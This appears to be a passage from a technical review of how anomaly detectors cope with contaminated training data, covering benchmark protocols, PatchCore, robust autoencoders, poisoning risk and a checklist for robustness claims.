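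Patra and Ben Taieb prove when the correction brings the model closer to the true distribution of normal data. The average of T/β over normal samples must exceed log Z, where Z is the average of exp(T/β) over the contaminated distribution the detector learned. If the evidence T is always 1 for normal samples and 0 for anomalies, with 10% contamination and β = 0.5, the average is 2 and log Z is about 1.91, so the condition holds. Checking it on real data requires samples known to be normal.

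The experiments covered seven image detectors and eight datasets at 10% contamination. With β = 0.5, the correction raised AUROC in 39 of the 56 combinations. The corrected score beat both the uncorrected detector and CLIP on its own in only 18 of them.

| Detector and data | Detector alone | CLIP alone | Combined, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, CIFAR-10 | 0.757 | 0.986 | 0.977 |
| DRÆM, MPDD (metal parts) | 0.623 | 0.600 | 0.670 |
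| Reverse Distillation, RealIAD (industrial parts) | 0.891 | 0.657 | 0.694 |

CLIP alone does better than the method on CIFAR-10, and on RealIAD weak evidence made a good detector much worse. The method therefore helps mainly when the two sources are about equally good and make different mistakes, which is hard to check without labels.

Patra and Ben Taieb propose setting β automatically, by dividing the entropy of the evidence's normality probabilities by the entropy of the detector's, so that the more confident source gets more weight. The published formula cannot do this, because it derives each probability from a sample's rank in the test set. Any two sets of scores without ties contain the same ranks, so the ratio is always about 1. Some of the results on tabular data do not look like those of a constant β of 1, so the code probably computes it differently.

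### What stands in for the contamination ratio

Some methods require the user to set the proportion of records to treat as suspected anomalies, and the others build an assumption about that proportion into their rules. The assumption is easiest to see when the training data contain no anomalies.

| Method | What sets the number of suspects | Effect on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, paired autoencoders | Assumed ratio | Each batch loses that share |
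| Qiu and colleagues, latent outlier exposure | Assumed ratio | That share trains as anomalies |
| Yoon and colleagues, vote | Percentage that each classifier flags | At least that percentage goes |
| Li and colleagues, time-series filter | Upper bound of 20% | Between 20% and 40% of windows go |
| Xia and colleagues, error cutoff | Best split of the errors into two groups | The upper group still goes |
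| Kim and colleagues, weights | Median score | Half the records get a weight of 0.5 or less |
| Masakuna and colleagues, similarity filter | The isolation forest's own cutoff | Some normal records go |
| Kamiguchi and Nishio, site filter | Split of the sites into two groups | The more distant group usually goes |

Underestimating the share of anomalies leaves some of them in the data. If 50 of 1,000 records are anomalies and the user assumes 2%, even a perfect ranking leaves 30 of them, and contamination falls only from 5% to 3.1%. If the user assumes 10%, a perfect ranking removes all 50 anomalies along with 50 normal records. When a method discards records, overestimating usually does less harm, because a plant's log contains many similar normal records. Li and colleagues found that their detectors performed about as well with more than a fifth of the data discarded as they did with clean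 data and no filter.

On CIFAR-10, Qiu and colleagues found that a wrong contamination ratio had only mild effects on latent outlier exposure, although the method trains on samples it has wrongly flagged as anomalies and one would expect an overestimate to harm it more. The hard version lost at most 0.014 of AUROC when the assumed ratio was off by five percentage points. The soft version was particularly robust to overestimates, and it outperformed refinement for errors of up to 15 points. These tests used features from a pretrained network, which probably separate the classes better than raw sensor readings would.

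Estimating the ratio is hard without labels. Patra and Ben Taieb describe two approaches by Perini and colleagues. One requires a similar dataset where the ratio is known and transfers it from there. The other, from 2023, fits a flexible mixture of Gaussians to the anomaly scores and infers how many samples belong to the anomalous part. Any estimate based on scores inherits their errors, including those from mistaking rare normal modes for attacks.

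Someone who can recognise an attack can estimate the contamination ratio by checking a random sample. If they check 200 records and find ten anomalies, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.4% to 9%. If they check 300 records and find none, the ratio is very probably below 1%. Either estimate is precise enough to choose a setting for most of these methods, and checking a sample takes less work than labelling the whole log.

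### Losing rare normal records

Filters remove some kinds of normal record more often than others. Masakuna and colleagues found that most of their method's false positives lay in or at the edges of sparse regions of the data. Their method kept at least 90% of the normal records, but if it removed 10% of them from a log of 10,000 records with 1% contamination, it would delete 990 normal records to remove at most 100 anomalies. Those 990 could include every record of the weekly cleaning cycle.

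Losing normal records also affects the alarm threshold. Suppose a log contains only normal records, and a filter removes the 5% with the highest scores. If the engineers set the threshold so that 1% of the remaining records exceed it, the detector will flag about 6% of new normal records, because nearly all records like the removed ones will also exceed it. At one record per second, that is about 5,100 flagged records a day instead of the intended 864. Setting the threshold on a sample of unfiltered records avoids this.

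Masakuna and colleagues suggest that people may need to check suspected anomalies before anyone deletes them. In a plant's log this takes less work than the number of flagged records implies, because events last for many consecutive seconds. A filter that flags 5% of the seven normal days selects about 30,000 records. If they came in 15-minute blocks, an engineer would have about 34 events to compare with the maintenance calendar, and could return the cleaning cycles to the training set before the final training run.

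## How robustness is tested, and what the tests leave out

Almost every robustness figure for these methods comes from an experiment in which researchers contaminated a dataset on purpose. Measuring the harm requires knowing which training samples are anomalies, and nobody knows that for an unaudited archive. With CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training and 1,000 test photographs for each of ten classes, the usual protocol works like this:

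1. Declare one class, say dogs, to be normal and the other nine anomalous.
2. Take the 5,000 training photographs of dogs and add photographs from the other classes until they reach the chosen contamination ratio.
3. Train the detector on the mixture without labels.
4. Score the 10,000 test photographs, of which 1,000 show dogs, and compute the AUROC.
5. Repeat with each class as the normal one, with several random seeds and with several ratios.

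For tables of records, Xu and colleagues follow the common convention of training on half of the normal records and testing on the other half plus all the anomalies. To contaminate the training half, a researcher then has to take anomalies out of the test set or copy them.

The protocol is cheap and repeatable, but each step involves a choice that can change the verdict on a detector.

### What a ratio of 10% refers to

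Some researchers state the number of anomalies as a share of the final training set, and others as a share of the clean samples they started with. If there are a anomalies for every normal sample, the contamination ratio is

ε = a / (1 + a)

so the SWaT study's budget of 10% comes to 9.1%. The gap is negligible for small budgets and large for big ones, such as the 0.9 anomalies per normal sample in Lai and colleagues' tests, which come to 47%. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* uses both conventions and names the one behind each experiment, which is all a reader needs.

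The contamination rate also depends on whether one counts images, patches or the patches a detector stores. PatchCore, a popular detector for product photographs, uses a pretrained network to turn each image into hundreds of patch descriptions and stores a small selection of them. It gives a test image a high score if one of its patches is far from all the stored ones. In the same study, 5% of the MVTec AD training photographs showed defects, but only about 0.4% of the patches did, because defects are small. Yet defective patches made up 6.5% of the stored selection, 16 times their share of all patches. This happens because PatchCore repeatedly picks the patch farthest from those it has already stored, which favours rare patches, including defects.

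### One detector, robust and fragile

Benchmarks such as MVTec AD have clean training photographs, so researchers who want to contaminate the training data have to take defective photographs from the test set. They can then remove those photographs from the test set ("no overlap") or leave them in ("overlap"). *SoftPatch* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested PatchCore both ways, with defective photographs equal to 10% of the clean ones. PatchCore's AUROC was 0.984 without overlap and 0.683 with it.

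*SoftPatch+* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added an intermediate version, in which the injected photographs are altered copies of test photographs, rotated by up to three degrees, shifted slightly or given random noise. It also used VisA, a collection of 10,821 photographs of 12 kinds of object. The table combines these results with one from Patra and Ben Taieb.

| Defective photographs in the training set | MVTec AD, 10% | VisA, 8% |
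|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.946 |
| Different from those in the test set | 0.984 | 0.944 |
| Altered copies of test photographs | 0.778 | 0.746 |
| Exact copies of test photographs | 0.683 | 0.272 (at 10%) |

The figures for exact copies depend almost entirely on how many test photographs the experimenters copied. If a defective patch is in the memory, the identical patch in the test set is at distance zero, so the copied photograph scores lower than a normal one. If this happens to every copy, the AUROC equals the share of defective test photographs that were not copied, multiplied by the AUROC on those photographs alone.

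For MVTec AD, contamination equal to 10% of the 3,629 clean training photographs means copying 363 of the 1,258 defective photographs. About 71% remain uncopied, which predicts an AUROC of 0.71 × 0.984 ≈ 0.70. For VisA, the experimenters would copy 866 of 1,200, which predicts 0.28 × 0.944 ≈ 0.26. Both predictions are close to the measured values. PatchCore's collapse in this setting therefore shows that it recognises photographs it has stored, and is little evidence of how it handles new defects.

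The choice of setting also changes the ranking of detectors. Wang and colleagues tested four existing detectors on MVTec AD. Without overlap, PatchCore did best, and the other three scored between 0.896 and 0.943. With altered copies in the training set, PatchCore came last, and C-Flow, which models the distribution of patch features, did best at 0.927.

Wang and colleagues defend the overlap setting by arguing that defects on a production line often look alike and that existing datasets are too small to contain many similar defects. Jiang and colleagues note that defects in MVTec AD look very different from one another, so a stored defect rarely matches a new one, and the test without overlap misses a risk that would appear on a line with a recurring fault. But a photograph rotated by three degrees still shows the same scratch on the same part, rather than a similar defect on another part.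 The risk for a given factory lies somewhere between the two settings, depending on how closely its new defects resemble earlier ones.

Removing the injected photographs from the test set also has drawbacks. At 5% contamination on VisA, 457 of the 1,200 defective photographs go into the training set. If all 12 categories are pooled, this lowers the chance level of average precision from about 0.56 to 0.44, so average precision can fall even if the detector has not changed. Wang and colleagues stop at 8% on VisA and 10% on MVTec AD in this setting because higher ratios leave too few defects for testing. They could go up to 40% only in the overlap setting.

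Patra and Ben Taieb use overlap for four industrial collections and no overlap for four others, and report all eight in one table. They label the columns, but an average over all eight would mix answers to two different questions.

### Anomalies borrowed from other classes

Ruff and colleagues sort anomaly benchmarks into three kinds: those that treat whole classes as anomalies, those with artificial anomalies, and those with real anomalies labelled by experts. They warn that whole classes may represent real anomalies poorly, because real anomalies can vary more widely and more subtly.

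A cat photo in a set of dog photos shows a different subject, whereas a faulty part looks like a good part with a scratch on it, and an attack on a plant may change two of 51 channels. Anomalies borrowed from other classes are also more varied than those in many real problems. Photographs from nine other classes have little in common, and varied anomalies do less damage than repeated ones, so these experiments probably understate the harm from a recurring attack or a systematic fault.

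Results on one kind of benchmark do not carry over well to another. Ruff and colleagues trained nine detectors on clean data and tested them on digits with artificial corruptions and on the real defects of MVTec AD. The table shows the AUROC of two of the detectors, averaged over the 15 categories of each dataset.

| Detector | Digits with artificial corruptions | Real product defects |
|---|---|---|
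| Autoencoder | 0.899 | 0.631 |
| PCA | 0.777 | 0.763 |

The autoencoder leads by 0.12 on the artificial corruptions but trails by 0.13 on the real defects, so someone who tested a robust autoencoder only on digits could easily overestimate its value in a factory.

Other benchmarks are too easy. Xu and colleagues left out KDD99, the source of the KDDCUP network data, because checking one feature at a time is enough to detect virtually all of its anomalies. A deep detector's robustness on such data may have little to do with the patterns it learned.

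Even a perfect score does not show what a detector responds to. In Ruff and colleagues' comparison, several detectors had an AUROC of 1 on digits with added stripes. When the team traced the scores back to individual pixels, they found that a one-class network reacted strongly to vertical edges, while the autoencoder also reacted to the corners of the image and to the digit itself. These detectors would probably give different results on another kind of anomaly.

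### Settings chosen with the answers in hand

Robust methods usually have more settings than the detectors they are compared with, so choosing those settings with true labels gives robust methods an advantage. Zhou and Paffenroth chose λ this way for the robust deep autoencoder.

If a method has 20 equally good settings whose measured AUROCs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the 20 will look about 0.037 better than it really is, on average, assuming independent and roughly normal errors. A competitor run once with default settings has no such advantage. Many of the gains reported for robust autoencoders are smaller than 0.037.

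The true contamination ratio is also a kind of label, and users will rarely know it exactly. Qiu and colleagues' test of latent outlier exposure with wrong ratios was therefore more informative than a test that supplies the exact ratio. Jiang and colleagues instead had their method discard 15% of patches for every category and noise level, though they had also studied how this setting affects results on the same benchmark.

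Setting thresholds on clean, labelled records, as Ozbek and colleagues did, raises a similar problem, because a plant with an unaudited archive has no such records.

### Measures and averages

AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, including many that no one would use. Ruff and colleagues suggest choosing a measure based on the decision that follows an alarm. If a bank's analysts can investigate 100 payments a day, the useful measure is the share of frauds among the 100 highest scores. If the bank blocks cards automatically, it should fix the number of false alarms it can tolerate and measure how many frauds it catches. Contamination may lower a detector's AUROC only slightly and still remove most of the anomalies from its highest scores.

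A robustness measure can miss a drop in performance that happens at low contamination. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* measures sensitivity by the relative loss of AUROC as contamination rises from 5% to 10%, from 10% to 15% and from 15% to 20%. On this measure, PatchCore's ability to locate defective pixels falls most, with losses above 20% on VisA. But the measure leaves out the step from 0% to 5%. On the SWaT log, the neighbour-based detectors had already collapsed at 1% contamination, so a similar measure would have made them look stable.

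Averages can also hide how often a method helps. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* tests CleanCon, a filter that keeps only the half of the training photographs that other photographs explain best. The filter improved the average over product categories in all 12 comparisons, which covered two datasets, two kinds of image features and three sets of injected defects. It helped in only 89 of 162 comparisons within single categories, which are more relevant to a factory that makes one product.

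The same study shows that the share of anomalies a cleaning method removes is a poor measure of how well the method works. Keeping 80% of the photographs instead of 50% let more defective patches into the memory in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but PatchCore and a related detector located defects better in all 12. The extra photographs probably contributed useful normal variation. On six categories without contamination, discarding half the photographs lowered average precision for defective pixels by 0.9 points.

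### Contamination that nobody planted

Some datasets contain anomalies that their creators overlooked. One is BTAD, a collection of 1,799 industrial photographs in three product categories. Jiang and colleagues' detector, SoftPatch, is PatchCore with a filter that removes suspicious patches and keeps the rest of each photograph. When they trained it on the original BTAD data, it did unexpectedly well on the second category. They looked through the training photographs and found many with small scratches.

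| BTAD category | PatchCore | PaDiM | SoftPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 02 (scratched parts in the training set) | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.934 |
| 03 | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.997 |

This is better evidence for a filter than planted defects provide, because the contamination is real and the defects recur. But Jiang and colleagues do not report results after removing the scratched photographs, so the table cannot show how much of PatchCore's weakness on the second category comes from contamination and how much from the difficulty of the product.

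In time series, the evidence is more indirect. *RoCA* (2025) presents a detector designed for contaminated data and compares it with COCA, a related detector without that protection. COCA did better on UCR, a small archive of time series. The paper attributes this to careful labeling, which is feasible for a small archive and would leave the training data clean and the protection unnecessary. This is plausible, but the cleanness of the data is inferred from COCA's better result. Confirming it would require inspecting the training series.

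Device infection rates give a rough idea of how much contamination is realistic in network logs. Kamiguchi and Nishio cite a 2023 Nokia report that gives a monthly infection rate of about 0.1% for connected devices, and of 2% in residential networks since 2019. At a rate of 0.1%, a site with 200 devices has an 18% chance of containing at least one infected device, so the 20 compromised sites out of 100 in their main simulation could be realistic for large sites. It is harder to believe that one infected device among 200 would produce half of a site's traffic, as the simulation assumes.

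### Deliberate poisoning

An experimenter who injects random attack records does not test what an adversary could do. In the two-axis example, an adversary who knows how the detector works can plant records at distance 10 instead of 5, and then needs only about 1% of the data to turn the autoencoder's line. The detector then also accepts later attacks at distance 5. The planted records need not resemble the attack they prepare for, so a test that injects copies of the test attacks may miss the cheapest strategy. (Planting such distant records has a risk for the adversary, since a simple filter might remove them.)

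PatchCore, a real detector, has the same weakness because it tends to store rare patches. On VisA, with one type of image feature, its memory stored 1% of all patches but about 41% of the defective ones, so an adversary would not need to plant many.

Among these experiments, the SWaT study's similarity-targeted injection comes closest to a poisoning test, but it did less harm than random injection when few records were injected. An adversary could always inject random records instead, so the random results give a better lower bound on the harm poisoning could do. Neither result gives an upper bound.

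Testing a detector on data that contain "adversarial" samples does not necessarily test its resistance to poisoning. Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla, who proposed the robust convolutional autoencoder, later mixed 1,050 photographs of stop signs with 100 that a program had altered to fool an image classifier. The alterations were not designed to mislead the anomaly detector's training, so these images are an unusual kind of contamination rather than poisoning.

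### Do robust autoencoders keep their advantage?

The stop signs come from Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla (2019), *Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks*, which also compares the robust convolutional autoencoder with a plain one on digits and CIFAR-10. The comparison isn't independent, but it is less biased than usual because the paper proposed a different detector, which the robust autoencoder beat on average. The contamination equalled 1% of the normal class for digits and 10% for CIFAR-10, where ε is therefore 9.1%.

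The table compares these results with those of researchers who had no stake in the robust method they tested. All figures are AUROC, averaged over classes or datasets where there are several.

| Test | Robust version | Plain autoencoder | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalapathy and colleagues, digits | 0.992 | 0.985 | 0.853 |
| Chalapathy and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.651 |
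| Chalapathy and colleagues, altered stop signs | 0.874 | 0.791 | 0.534 |
| Ding and colleagues, digits with fours as normal | 0.863 | 0.857 | not compared here |
| Lindenbaum and colleagues, 13 datasets | 0.841 | not compared here | 0.918 |
| Xu and colleagues, ten clean datasets | 0.753 | not compared here | 0.776 |

In the rows for Ding and Lindenbaum, the robust version is Zhou and Paffenroth's robust deep autoencoder. In the last row, it is Liu and colleagues' pair of autoencoders, which select training samples for each other.

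The robust convolutional autoencoder scored higher than a plain autoencoder on 19 of the 20 digit and CIFAR-10 classes, but its average lead was only 0.007 on digits and 0.010 on CIFAR-10. Chalapathy and colleagues tested only one contamination level per dataset and had no clean baseline, so it is unclear whether this lead has anything to do with contamination.

The robust autoencoder's large lead over the plain autoencoder on stop signs probably doesn't come from the noise matrix N. Chalapathy and colleagues also ran the robust autoencoder with λ = 0, and it scored 0.875, slightly better than the standard version. In the published objective, λ = 0 would let N absorb every error and leave the network with nothing to learn, so "λ = 0" probably means that they switched N off. If so, the lead comes from some other difference in the networks or their training.

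Whether autoencoders beat an isolation forest depends on the data. Both kinds of autoencoder do much better than the forest on images, where the relations between pixels matter, but the forest tends to win on tables. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, it beat the paired autoencoders on eight of ten datasets. Liu and colleagues had reported a lead of 0.013 over the forest for their method, but they used different datasets and contaminated training data, whereas Xu and colleagues trained on clean data. The reversal suggests that the protection gains nothing when there is no contamination, although we can't tell whether the protection itself does harm because the comparison didn't include a plain autoencoder.

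More recent contamination studies add little evidence about robust autoencoders. The SWaT study of 2026 includes two autoencoders among its eleven detectors, but neither is robust. Patra and Ben Taieb test seven detectors for images and five for tables, none of them a robust autoencoder. Kamiguchi and Nishio compare against latent outlier exposure because, they state, it consistently outperforms earlier approaches, including the robust deep autoencoder, particularly on tables. On this evidence, robust autoencoders offer a modest gain over plain ones on some image tasks and no dependable gain over an isolation forest on tables.

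### A checklist for a claim of robustness

A test that supports such a claim would meet these conditions:

1. It states contamination as a share of the final training set, counted in the units the detector trains on, such as records, windows or patches.
2. It includes a clean baseline and at least one level at or below 1%, since some detectors lose most of their performance there.
3. It uses the same test set at every level, with no injected sample in it. Results for finding anomalies inside the training set appear separately.
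4. It splits time series by event, so that seconds of the same attack never fall on both sides.
5. It tests on anomalies like the injected ones and, separately, on anomalies of other kinds.
6. It includes repeated copies of one anomaly as well as scattered ones.
7. If the claim covers poisoning, it lets an adversary who knows both the detector and its defence choose the injected records within a fixed budget, and reports the worst result.
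8. It keeps a rare normal mode in the training data, such as a weekly cleaning cycle, and reports how often the detector flags that mode.
9. It chooses all settings without true labels, gives every method the same number of trials and tries wrong contamination ratios.
10. It sets thresholds on contaminated data as well as on clean data, and reports the resulting false alarms and missed anomalies beside AUROC and average precision.
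11. It compares the method with the same network without the robust part, and with an isolation forest.
12. It reports every dataset and the spread between seeds, with the performance at each level as well as the drop.
13. It includes at least one dataset with natural contamination, which someone has inspected closely enough to train a clean version for comparison.
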